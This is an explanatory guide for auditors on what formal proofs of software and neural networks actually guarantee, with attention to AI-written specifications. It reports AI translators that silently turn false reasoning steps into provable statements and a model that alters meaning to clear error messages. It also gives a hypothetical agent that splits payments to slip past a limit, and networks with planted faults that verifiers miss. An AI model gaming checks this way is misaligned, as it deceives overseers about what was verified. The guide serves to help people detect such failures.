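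for every input shorter than 64 MB, and every run that the description of RISC-V and Linux allows, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

A memory-safety error is an access to memory that the program should not touch. An assertion is a check that programmers add to stop the program if something is wrong. No fuzz test could try every input under 64 MB, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

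EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) supplies most of the details needed to restate the claim:

*Normal exit on every input under 64 MB (A), for 239 fuzz-test entry points in 123 libraries, compiled for RISC-V (B), was shown by machine-checked proofs in Rocq (C), assuming a single-threaded static program, a fixed memory budget and Linux as described (D), by Anthropic and Theorem using Claude (E), with some other entry points left unproved (F).*

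"Single-threaded" means that the program does one thing at a time. "Static" means that all the library code it needs is inside one file.

Under those conditions, the result rules out a class of attacks. Suppose an output filter uses one of the libraries to open attached documents before screening them. If the filter's makers built it in the same way and called the library as the fuzz test does, no document under 64 MB could crash that step or corrupt memory during it, so an attacker would have to disable the filter some other way.

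The theorem does not require the library to produce the right output. The library could open a document, silently drop a paragraph and exit normally, and the filter would then approve the document after checking only part of it. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the entry point doesn't call. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report, the researchers proved a stronger result for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format conforms to the format's published standard.

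OpenNET reports that the proof attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data, which may let an attacker take control. A proof attempt can find such a fault because the prover must show that every write stays within its limits, and the proof fails at any write that doesn't. Fuzzing finds the fault only if a random input triggers it.

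Claude also wrote patches for bugs it found. If a library needed a patch, a no-crash theorem can apply only to the patched code, so a vendor who ships an unpatched copy can't rely on it. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for entry points that needed no code changes, the specifications of those it could not prove, and trusted components that had not been public, and has invited outsiders to check them. A vendor should not count a library as verified if the proof attempt failed, although the failure does not mean that the library has a bug.

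Anthropic also acknowledges a larger limit. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the standard collection of basic routines on most Linux systems, which the program loads from a separate file at start-up. The proofs cover static programs on RISC-V that use musl, a smaller alternative to glibc. The theorems therefore do not automatically transfer to the usual setup, but the bugs and patches are useful on any processor because they concern the libraries' own code.

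### Zellic's proof for x86

A week later the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof for x86, the type of processor in most servers and many personal computers. Leip (2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*) believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a complete run of a static x86 program with glibc under Linux. The proof is written in Lean and follows the program from when Linux starts it until it exits.

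The comparison with RISC-V shows why this was difficult. Before a program's own code begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V. Musl's RISC-V routine for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions and 4 jumps, while the glibc version that Zellic had to analyse has 316 and 45.

glibc contains several versions of such routines and picks one to suit the processor. This makes the first of Leip's assumptions important: the processor must match the one in the developers' own test machine. On a different x86 chip, glibc may choose other instructions, which the proof does not cover. The proof also assumes that Linux never refuses the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside interferes with the program. Finally, it assumes that nobody has changed glibc's tuning options and that a small piece of code that Linux places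 in every program is either the tested version or absent.

The theorem allows the program to crash during start-up, though it restricts what the program may do before crashing. Every run that reaches the program's main part must end in the specified way. For a rule checker, a crash at start-up might be harmless if the agent then cannot issue refunds, but serious if refunds go through unchecked, so the buyer would have to find out which happens.

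Leip describes the release as a research preview with proofs of only some statements about some programs. The release shows that binary proofs are possible on common processors, but the Anthropic and Theorem results cover far more software.

### Where people have found faults in verified software

CompCert, a verified compiler for C, is a good test of what proofs achieve because researchers have searched it for bugs for many years. Its theorem states that if compilation succeeds and the C program does nothing that the language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of a list, the compiled code behaves as the source requires.

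In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested CompCert and other compilers with random programs. All the other compilers had faults in their middle stages, which rearrange code to make it faster. CompCert's middle stages have proofs, and the researchers found no such faults there in about six years of processor time. They did find bugs in parts of CompCert that the proofs did not yet cover.

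Monniaux and Boulmé looked for where errors could still enter CompCert. They note that some of its past bugs could make it produce wrong code without warning. Possible sources of error include the descriptions of C and of the processor, and the links to outside code. They also examined the extractor, which turns Rocq definitions into a runnable program. They knew of no extractor bug that would make CompCert produce wrong code, but CompCert may be the only major project that uses the extractor, so few people have tested it.

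Distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network, show a similar pattern. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave customers wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and disks, three were in specifications, two were in verification tools, and none were in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. One system, for example, relied on each message arriving at most once, but its network connection could deliver duplicates.

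More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reported a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run. Fuzzing a Lean-verified implementation of zlib had exposed the bug. The proofs about zlib still held, but a user's program could have failed anyway.

These are only a few projects, and most had unusually skilled developers, so a start-up's first proof may not leave as few faults in the code it covers. SP1's missing and unfinished proofs show how much worse the results can be. But where a proof is complete and its theorem is the right one, ordinary testing is most useful on the code just outside the proved part. For the refund checker, that is the code that reads the request and the code that passes the verdict to the payment system.

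### What to check before accepting a proof

An auditor can check most of what matters in four steps, with help from somebody who knows the proof assistant.

1. Rerun the proof on a computer that the vendor does not control. The vendor should supply the proof files and the exact versions of the proof assistant, the product and any standard it refers to. Gunton recommends that developers rebuild the proofs after every change to the code they cover. If the vendor considers the files secret, an outside laboratory can run them under a confidentiality agreement.

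2. List the axioms and the unfinished steps. In Lean, the command `#print axioms` followed by a theorem's name lists everything the theorem assumes without proof, including unfinished steps, which Lean marks with the word "sorry". Rocq's equivalent is `Print Assumptions`. All six SP1 theorems about loading data from memory depended on a "sorry". The auditor must also read the theorem's hypotheses, because these commands don't list them. A good result looks like the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a famous statement about whole numbers, that Anthropic published. Its 13 million lines use only Lean's three standard axioms. A comparator, a program that checks a theorem against an independent statement of it, confirmed that Claude had proved the right theorem.

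3. Match the proved program to the shipped one. For a binary proof, the auditor can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for both. If the fingerprints differ, the proof is about another program. If they agree and the program is dynamically linked, the auditor should also compare the separate library files, since a system update can replace them. For a source-level proof, the auditor should compare the source versions and ask which compiler built the product. A proof about an abstraction has no file to match, so the vendor must explain how it keeps the description and the code in step.

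4. Get the assumption list in writing, preferably in the contract. Proofcraft (2026), which maintains the proofs about the seL4 microkernel, announced in August that the security proofs for 64-bit ARM processors were complete, and linked to a public list of assumptions in the same sentence. The buyer should compare each item with their own processors, operating system, settings and data. If the list has a 64 MB limit and customers upload 200 MB files, the buyer can reject large files before they reach the product or ask the vendor for a new proof.

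## How to test whether the specification asks for the right thing

An auditor who has rerun a proof, read its axioms and matched it to the shipped program knows the theorem is true of the product, but the theorem may still be of no use to the buyer. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) distinguishes a sound checker, which accepts only what meets the formal specification, from a faithful formal specification, which means the same as the requirement people wrote in ordinary language. A proof assistant's kernel provides soundness but cannot check faithfulness. A manager's signature on the specification doesn't establish faithfulness either, because it only records a decision.

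### A payment limit in four lines

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers. The finance director's policy is that no supplier may receive more than $1,000 in a day unless a manager approves. A vendor sells a checker that allows or blocks each payment, and has proved that it meets this specification:

1. amount > 0
2. if amount ≤ 1000, then verdict = allow
3. if amount > 1000 and approved = yes, then verdict = allow
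4. if amount > 1000 and approved = no, then verdict = block

Line 1 is a precondition, an assumption about the input that the proof relies on. The other lines are postconditions, which state what the checker must do with an input that meets it. They look complete because they give exactly one verdict for every positive amount.

But they have the same weakness as the refund rule that let through three refunds of $400. An agent that wants to pay a supplier $1,200 can send $600 in the morning and $600 in the afternoon, and line 2 requires the checker to allow both. If an engineer added a running total to the checker and blocked the second payment, the proof would fail, because the specification forbids the behaviour that the finance director wants.

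### How a correct proof can be worthless

The split payment is an example of a missing case. *VERINA* (2025), a set of tests for AI-written code and specifications, contains a simpler one. A program had to return a number's digits in reverse order, without leading zeros. The AI-written specification left out the rule about zeros, so it accepted the digits 2, 1, 0 (the number 012) when the right answer was 2, 1.

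A vacuous proof is worse. It holds only because its conditions can never be met or its conclusion requires nothing. Suppose the vendor's engineer cannot prove line 4 and changes line 1 to "0 < amount ≤ 1000". Lines 3 and 4 now apply only to payments that line 1 excludes. A checker that allows every payment therefore satisfies all four lines, and the kernel accepts the proof.

AI systems make this kind of change too. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that translate mathematical reasoning into Lean. One correct step was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 3^x × 9 = 5 × 9 = 45. Kimina, an AI model trained for such translations, correctly declared x a real number (x is about 1.46).

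The researchers then changed 45 to 51, which made the step false. This time Kimina declared x a natural number. 3^x is then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and never equals 5. A statement about every x with 3^x = 5 is automatically true if there is no such x, so the false step became a provable theorem. The same proof would work with any other number in place of 51.

A conclusion can also be trivially true. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a well-known theorem, roughly that a continuous curve over a closed interval has a highest point. In the faithful version, there is one point x where the curve is at least as high as at every point y. In another, for every point y there is some point x where the curve is at least as high as at y, which is true of any curve because x can be y itself. The third omits the requirement that the set of points is not empty, which makes it false.

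Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements. Anyone who tries to prove the false one will at least run into trouble. The trivial one is easy to prove, which is why *The Faithfulness Gap* considers it the most likely type of error in practice. An equally trivial conclusion for the payment checker would be "verdict = allow or verdict = block".

A formal text can look right in every word while a definition elsewhere changes its meaning. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The original statement says that a nonempty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library defines their "inverse" as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition but does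 not contain the identity matrix. Three human reviewers scored the translation's faithfulness at 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. In a payment specification, "today" could cause the same problem if a software library defines it by London time and the company is in Singapore.

### How often AI-written specifications go wrong

AI can now write specifications as well as proofs, so the formal specification a buyer reads may be AI-generated. Several groups have measured how faithful such specifications are.

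Cornish and colleagues started with 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. An AI model broke each step with a small change, and eight AI systems translated both versions into Lean. Another program then tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translator should turn the broken step into a false statement. All four systems specially trained for translation often turned it into a true one, which the researchers call silent correction. Goedel, the best system at translating correct steps, silently corrected the most on the three harder problem sets. The four general-purpose AI models did this much less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the specialised systems learned silent correction because their training rewarded provable statements.

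Zhang and colleagues had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. The agent produced translations that compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them as well-formed, for 87.2% of the statements, but two AI judges accepted translations as faithful for only 57.7%. (Tolmach and Klaus cite slightly higher figures for this study, 89.5% and 60.5%.) Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority confirmed 54 as real errors. Almost a quarter of the statements therefore ended up as valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

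Error messages from Lean contributed to this, because an AI model can get rid of an error message by changing what the statement means. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could see Lean's error messages and try again, it produced 203, and the judges accepted 127. The messages helped a great deal, but the judges also rejected more of the translations that compiled, 76 instead of 9.

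Newer AI models do much better. About 95% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled on the first attempt, and GPT-5.2, now the only judge, accepted 83% for each model. A closer review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 rejected translations. Most of the other rejections were the judge's mistakes or came from faulty textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, so the total number of errors could be higher.

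This pattern follows from simple arithmetic. Let *e* be the share of specifications that are wrong, *f* the share of correct ones that a judge rejects, and *m* the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Then

share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f]

Suppose an AI judge rejects 10% of correct specifications and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If 30% of the specifications are wrong, 79% of those it rejects will actually be wrong. If only 1% are wrong, that figure drops to 8%. An auditor who uses an AI judge on a good vendor's specifications should expect most rejections to be false alarms, and should have a person check each one before complaining to the vendor.

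*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) is closer to specifying software than translating textbook theorems is. AI agents wrote specifications for 581 programming-contest problems in Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs, and the researchers ran each specification against hidden examples. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, other leading AI models 51.1–57.8%, and open-source ones 21.5–25.5%. The agents often failed to specify problems they could write correct code for. Their specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones.

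Giving the AI model the code along with the requirement can make the specification worse if the code is faulty. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that only about a quarter of incorrect programs received a specification that was both well-formed and consistent with the requirement. When a specification let a faulty program pass, it was usually because the model had copied the program's mistake. A vendor who generates the specification from the finished code may therefore prove only that the code matches a description of its own behavior, including any mistakes.

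Whole systems are harder still. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) asked AI models to describe eleven pieces of real software in TLA+, a language for system designs. The researchers checked whether each description was well-formed, ran, matched the real software, and kept certain safety rules, such as never letting two programs hold the same lock at once. To test the match, which they call conformance, they recorded the software running and checked whether the description allowed each recorded step.

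SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, an article by the team behind the benchmark, gives results for newer AI models. The leading ones scored near 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on conformance. When asked to describe Etcd, a database that uses the published Raft algorithm, Claude returned essentially the specification from the Raft paper's appendix. It was well-formed and ran, but it described little of Etcd's own code. Claude also described how the servers of a system called ZooKeeper elect a leader. The real software replaces a server's old vote with its new one, but Claude's description kept both, which can make the vote count wrong.

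The team's specialised agent, Specula, now gets full marks for conformance on the same tasks. AI can therefore describe these systems accurately, but knowing that a specification is well-formed gives a buyer almost no evidence that it is accurate.

### Specification faults in real software

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes two faults in its collection of AI-written security software that none of the proofs caught. One was in FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. A routine packed two bits of the message into each number it sent, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The program passed the published tests for that version, but the tests for the larger versions exposed the fault.

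The paper's own summary of the proofs shows that, for FrodoKEM, they established only the absence of run-time errors, such as reading outside the allotted memory. No theorem specified how many bits to pack, so a wrong number could not make any of them fail. The paper nevertheless presents the error as a correct proof of a wrong specification.

The second fault was in the program's version of SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. Both ends compute their encryption keys from several values in a fixed order, and the AI agent swapped two of them. The opening exchange seemed to work because it does not depend on that order, but the first encrypted message exchanged with OpenSSH failed. If the developers had tested the program only against another copy of itself, both copies would have made the same swap and the connection would have worked.

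A public dispute in February 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to learn what a proof covers. It concerned libcrux, the library with the wrong rounding constant, which the company Cryspen develops. Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, and Cryspen's chief research scientist, Bhargavan, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). Bhargavan stressed that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that the code repository documents which modules those are, and that libcrux was still a pre-release. Bhargavan added that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code.

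Symbolic Software responded by reporting three faults in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard for quantum-resistant key exchange. The first was an incorrect rounding constant. One function must compute x × 3329 / 2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. The usual method is to add half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing, and then round down. The specification added 1664 instead, which is correct for a neighbouring function that divides by 3329. For d = 1 and x = 0, the specification gives 1664 / 2 = 832, when the answer should be 0. The second was a missing conversion between two ways of writing a polynomial. The third was a claim that numbers between 0 and 4095 fit into a single bit.

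The running code was right in all three places, so these faults did not weaken anybody's encryption. But correct code cannot meet a wrong specification, so a completed proof should have been impossible. According to Symbolic Software, the library's default settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them, although a status page listed one of the modules as fully verified. According to Bhargavan's article, the team must reverify all the code before accepting any change. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but the repository is public, so anyone can inspect the settings. The article does not address the three faults because Symbolic Software published them in response to it.

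Cryspen had as much interest in the outcome as its critic, but the two agree on more than their tone suggests. Bhargavan acknowledges that developers twice found errors in the specifications of HACL*, an older verified library, and had to change the code and proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), the critic's full paper, lists thirteen faults in Cryspen's libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four were in specifications or proofs, including one that Symbolic Software found in the code for a signature standard a few days later. The count supports both Bhargavan's view that most bugs lie outside the verified part and Kobeissi's view that buyers cannot take the verified part on trust.

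Kobeissi found the same types of failure in AWS's verified cryptographic library, but the projects differed in two ways that a buyer can ask about: how well they documented the scope of their proofs and whether they ran the proofs automatically.

### Reading the specification and trying examples

The easiest test is to have someone who did not write the specification read only the formal text, write down in ordinary language what it permits, and give that description to the person responsible for the policy. For the payment checker, the reader would write something like "payments up to $1,000 go through, and larger ones need approval". The finance director would notice that the words "supplier" and "day" are missing.

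An auditor can do a rough version of this test in a few minutes by listing the things the policy mentions and looking for each one in the specification. The policy mentions a supplier, an amount, a day and an approval, but the four-line specification contains only the amount and the approval. Without variables for the supplier and the date, it cannot express a daily limit per supplier, no matter how good the proof is.

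One reader is not enough, since the matrix statement received grades of 10, 5 and 2. AI models can serve as additional readers, but several of them may miss the same problem. Tan cites research on more than 350 language models, which found that their errors were strongly correlated, even between models from different companies.

An AI judge can miss many faulty specifications even when a human expert agrees with nearly all the ones it accepts. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. Zhang and colleagues found that a human expert agreed with 67 of 70 translations that their judges had accepted. If 20 of 100 specifications are faulty, a judge that misses 26% of those and accepts all 80 good ones will accept about 85, of which about 5, or 6%, are faulty. For a safety product, those 5 faulty specifications matter more than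 the high rate of agreement.

Concrete examples are a stronger test because the answer does not depend on how anyone reads the formula. The first four rows below show the kinds that Agarwal and colleagues use. The fifth applies the same idea to a sequence of payments.

| Example | What the policy says | What the four lines do |
|---|---|---|
| A request to pay $250 | Valid input | Accept it |
| A request to pay −$50 | Invalid input | Exclude it |
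| $1,500, approved, verdict "allow" | Right | Accept it |
| $1,500, not approved, verdict "allow" | Wrong | Reject it |
| $600 twice to one supplier in a day, not approved, verdict "allow" both times | Wrong | Accept it |

The last row exposes the fault. A vendor who tries only single payments would miss it, so the buyer should supply some of the examples. The best ones come from people who know how others cheat, such as the accounts department, which probably remembers how employees got around the last spending limit. Agarwal and colleagues took part of their test set from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. These exposed faulty specifications that the official tests had missed.

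*VerusEval* (2026) scores such examples by giving a specification credit for rejecting a wrong output only if the specification also accepts the input. Otherwise, the vacuous version of the payment limit, which excludes all amounts above $1,000, would appear to pass the fourth row.

### Planting faults and looking for vacuous proofs

An auditor can also ask the vendor to break the product on purpose and run the proof again. If the vendor raises the limit in the checker's code from 1,000 to 10,000, the checker will allow an unapproved payment of $5,000. Line 4 forbids this, so the proof should fail. If the vendor makes the checker block everything, the proof should fail on line 2. If the proof still succeeds after such a change, the specification doesn't constrain the part that the vendor broke. With the vacuous version of line 1, for example, the proof would still succeed after the vendor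 raised the limit.

When an AI model translates the policy into logic, the auditor can plant the fault in the policy instead, as Cornish and colleagues did with their reasoning steps. For example, the auditor can change $1,000 to $10,000 in the English text and have the model translate it again. If the formal text still contains 1,000, the model is filling in a likely figure instead of translating the one in the policy.

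Planted faults would not have revealed the split payments. The checker has no running total, so the engineer has nothing to break.

Vacuous proofs need their own search, which has three parts:

1. For each line, find an example that meets its condition and the preconditions. An amount of $250 will do for line 2, and $1,500 with and without approval for lines 3 and 4. The vacuous version fails here, because no amount is both at most 1,000 and above it.
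2. Ask the prover to derive a contradiction from the preconditions alone. If it succeeds, nothing can meet them. If it fails, it may just not have found the contradiction, so an actual example is better evidence.
3. Replace the product with an arbitrary function and try to prove the theorem again. If the proof succeeds, the conclusion is true of any product whatsoever.

The vendor's engineers can do all this quickly once the proof exists, and the auditor can keep the examples from the first step as a record.

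### Running the specification beside the code

A formal specification can also describe the program incorrectly. Tolmach and Klaus recommend turning the specification into a runnable program, giving it and the real product the same generated inputs, and comparing the results. This takes little effort and catches some translation errors, but it does not prove that the two are equivalent. It would have caught the wrong constant in libcrux at the first zero input, where the specification gives 832 and the code gives 0. Some specifications only check results rather than compute them. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus so that such a specification can run as ordinary code and accept or reject each result.

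For software whose behaviour depends on what happened before, the auditor needs recordings of the software running. SysMoBench splits each recording into pieces, each consisting of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it, and checks whether the specification allows each piece. In one run, one way of taking a lock never occurred, so the score for that action was based on no data. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of recorded cases per action as well as the pass rate.

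This test can also miss faults. The payment checker and its four-line specification would give the same result for every payment, because both ignore earlier payments. To expose the fault, the auditor needs an independent record of what should have happened, such as last year's payments with the accounts staff's decisions. On some days, the staff will have stopped a second payment that the specification would allow.

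The repair is to add a total, defined as everything that the agent has already paid the same supplier that day:

1. amount > 0
2. if total + amount ≤ 1000, then verdict = allow
3. if total + amount > 1000 and approved = yes, then verdict = allow
4. if total + amount > 1000 and approved = no, then verdict = block

The second payment of $600 now brings the sum to $1,200, and the checker must block it. The specification has to calculate this total from the record of payments. If it uses the checker's own counter instead, a checker whose counter always shows zero would satisfy all four lines and still let every split payment through. The auditor can test this by asking the engineer to delete the code that updates the counter. The proof should then fail.

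The new version also raises questions that were hard to see in the old one. As written, it requires another approval for a $50 payment in the afternoon even if a manager approved $1,500 that morning. An agent could still send $1,000 just before midnight and $1,000 just after, or pay two accounts that belong to the same supplier. Only the finance director can decide whether these results are acceptable. Each decision should go into the set of examples, so that the vendor can rerun them whenever somebody changes the specification.

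## What can be verified when the product contains a neural network

The payment policy can be written in four lines of logic because it is about amounts, dates and approvals, which a program already stores as values. Suppose instead that a vendor sells a camera system for warehouse vehicles. A neural network receives each image and outputs "stop" or "drive on", and the vendor promises in its brochure that the system never harms a person.

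A formal specification would have to begin "for every image that shows a person in the vehicle's path", and nobody knows how to write that as a condition on pixel values. Galois, a formal methods company, gives the example of trying to define what relationship between pixels makes an image show a stop sign and not a tree. Engineers use neural networks for tasks like these, where people recognise the right answer but can't define it. If the vendor had the definition, it could program the rule directly and would hardly need the network.

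Vendors and researchers therefore prove narrower properties about a network's numerical inputs and outputs. One of the most common is local robustness, which addresses a known weakness of neural networks: noise too faint for a person to see can change the answer. Galois mentions a picture of a dog that a network classifies as an ostrich.

### Local robustness

A network is locally robust at an input x if every input within distance e of x gets the same answer as x:

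for every x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ e, answer(x′) = answer(x)

Distance here usually means the largest change in any single number. For an image, e limits how much brighter or darker each pixel may become.

A tiny case shows how such a proof works. A system has two inputs, a and b, computes the score 2a − b, and stops the vehicle if the score is above zero. At the input (1, 1) the score is 1, so the vehicle stops. The score is lowest when a is as small as possible and b as large as possible:

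e = 0.3: lowest score = 2 × 0.7 − 1.3 = 0.1

e = 0.4: lowest score = 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.2

The lowest score is 1 − 3e, which is above zero when e is below one third, so the system is robust at (1, 1) for any such e. The property therefore holds for e = 0.3 but fails for e = 0.4, where the input (0.6, 1.4) is a counterexample.

The proof does not show that "stop" is the right answer at (1, 1). A network that outputs "drive on" for every image is perfectly robust but would hit people. The proof also does not cover inputs far from x, such as (1, 5), where the score is −3. If a vendor proves robustness around 500 photographs, that proof does not cover a worker in a costume who resembles none of them.

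Another problem is that researchers often set e to only one or two steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. Fog can change nearly every pixel by much more than that, glare can wipe out a whole patch, and worn paint can change a few pixels completely. All three may fall outside distance e, while the proof covers countless speckled patterns that no camera would record.

Some researchers define the changes more realistically. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of problems called MetaRoom, in which the camera moves and a detailed 3D scan of the room determines how the image changes. The moves are tiny, though, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. In another set, a second neural network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the verifier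 checks the classifier on everything the generator can produce within a given range. The generator is part of the environment model, so somebody has to check whether its slanted digits look like real ones.

Vendors may also quote a "certified accuracy", the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. Ladner and colleagues give figures for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, but its certified accuracy for changes of up to 2 brightness steps was 66.04%. A network trained to withstand 8 steps classified 57.19% correctly, with 35.49% certified. Each certified image has its own proof, but the percentage is a test score, and the proofs do not cover new photographs that a customer takes.

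### What neural network verifiers can handle

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. The tiny case was easy because the score is a single formula. Suppose a network computes the same score in two steps:

u = a + b

v = 2b − a

score = u − v

With e = 0.3, u is at least 1.4 and v is at most 1.9. A verifier that keeps only these ranges calculates a lower bound of 1.4 − 1.9 = −0.5 for the score, so it can't prove the property, even though the true minimum is 0.1. The bound is too low because u is lowest when b = 0.7 and v is highest when b = 1.3, and b can't have both values at once. A better verifier also keeps the formulas, simplifies u − v to 2a − b, and gets the true minimum of 0.1.

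Many networks also replace negative intermediate results with zero. If a result could be positive or negative within distance e, the verifier may have to consider both cases. Forty such results could produce 2^40 combinations, or about a trillion. The leading verifiers rule out most combinations in bulk and split up only what remains, but they still run out of time on some problems. They then report "unknown", which a vendor should not count as a pass.

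Results from VNN-COMP, an annual competition, show what current verification tools can do. Thirteen tools took part in 2026, and the main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of one network, one property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or about 94%, by proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, settled 3,108.

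These results don't mean that a verifier could handle 94% of commercial networks, because the participants voted on which problem sets to include and researchers had simplified some of the networks to make them easier to verify. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters (the learned numbers, also called weights), but most of the others are far smaller. The two vision transformers use the same basic design as large language models, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters each, compared with billions of parameters in a large language model.

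Verifiers can check many properties besides robustness. In one example, a network estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last, and the verifier checks that the estimate moves in the right direction as the sensor readings change. In another, a network plans the output of power stations, and the verifier checks that the plan doesn't break the limits on voltage and power flow by more than a set tolerance.

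Verifiers make mistakes. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once. The worst tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. A verifier is therefore part of the trusted base, and it is usually much larger than the kernel of a proof assistant. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that another program can check. Until then, an auditor can run a second verifier from a different team on the same network and property.

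The best-known success is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the aircraft's positions and movements, and five outputs, one for each possible instruction. Researchers published ten properties to check on these networks in 2017. Some of the original checks took days and some never finished, but the competition now allows 116 seconds for each.

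ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs have a physical meaning. An engineer can write a rule such as "if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is not 'clear of conflict'", and the verifier can check it for a whole range of distances and speeds. An engineer can't write such a rule for the warehouse camera, because "a person is straight ahead" is not one of its inputs.

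### When the deployed arithmetic differs from the proof

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which have unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits and round the rest. In single precision, a common format, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, so

2^24 + 1 − 2^24 = 0

In double precision, which keeps more digits, the answer is 1. The order of the steps also matters, even in double precision, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, and the order may change with the number of images it processes at once.

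Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used these differences to hide faults from verifiers. They added neurons that compute sums like the ones above to a network that recognises handwritten digits. Depending on how the sum comes out, these neurons either leave the network's answers unchanged or make them wrong. One altered network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another scored 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when the same kind of processor handled one at a time.

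The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups on the altered networks. All ten detected the simplest fault that depended on the order of addition. None detected the fault that depended on precision or the hardest order-dependent fault, although the latter was not triggered in any of the eight environments tested. These verifiers had been called sound, which may be true for ideal arithmetic, but a buyer runs the network on a real processor, where precision and the order of addition can change the output.

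Somebody has to plant such a fault, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary networks often fail this way. If a network has no planted fault, a large margin helps protect the proof against rounding errors. In the tiny case, the usual rounding errors would be far too small to matter if the lowest score were 0.1, but they might matter if it were 0.00000001. An auditor can ask for the smallest margin in the proofs. Margins don't protect against a planted fault, which matters if the vendor got its network from somebody else.

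Szász and colleagues suggest that a workable verifier would need a deployment where the order, precision and rounding of the arithmetic never vary, and would have to follow the same steps itself, but they don't offer one. The competition's organisers face a milder version of this problem when they check counterexamples very close to the boundary between two answers. They fixed the software version so that others could reproduce their decisions, but they acknowledge that the result may still depend on the software.

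### Proved rules around a language model

Robustness is even harder to define for text, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence while a complete rewrite can preserve it. One set of VNN-COMP problems, safeNLP, works around this with a language model that converts each sentence into 30 numbers. A small network classifies the numbers, for example to recognise when somebody asks whether they are talking to a robot. The researchers generate rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their numbers, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives the same answer everywhere in the box.

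One proposed use of such networks is to filter what reaches a larger AI system. But the small network has about 4,000 parameters, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers. If an attacker finds a rewording that lands outside the box, the proof doesn't apply.

Proofs about the behaviour of whole AI systems remain a research goal. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work, and formal verification of security properties came ninth in importance. Such verification would aim to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as sending data out without authorisation. For now, vendors put rules around the language model and prove nothing about the model itself.

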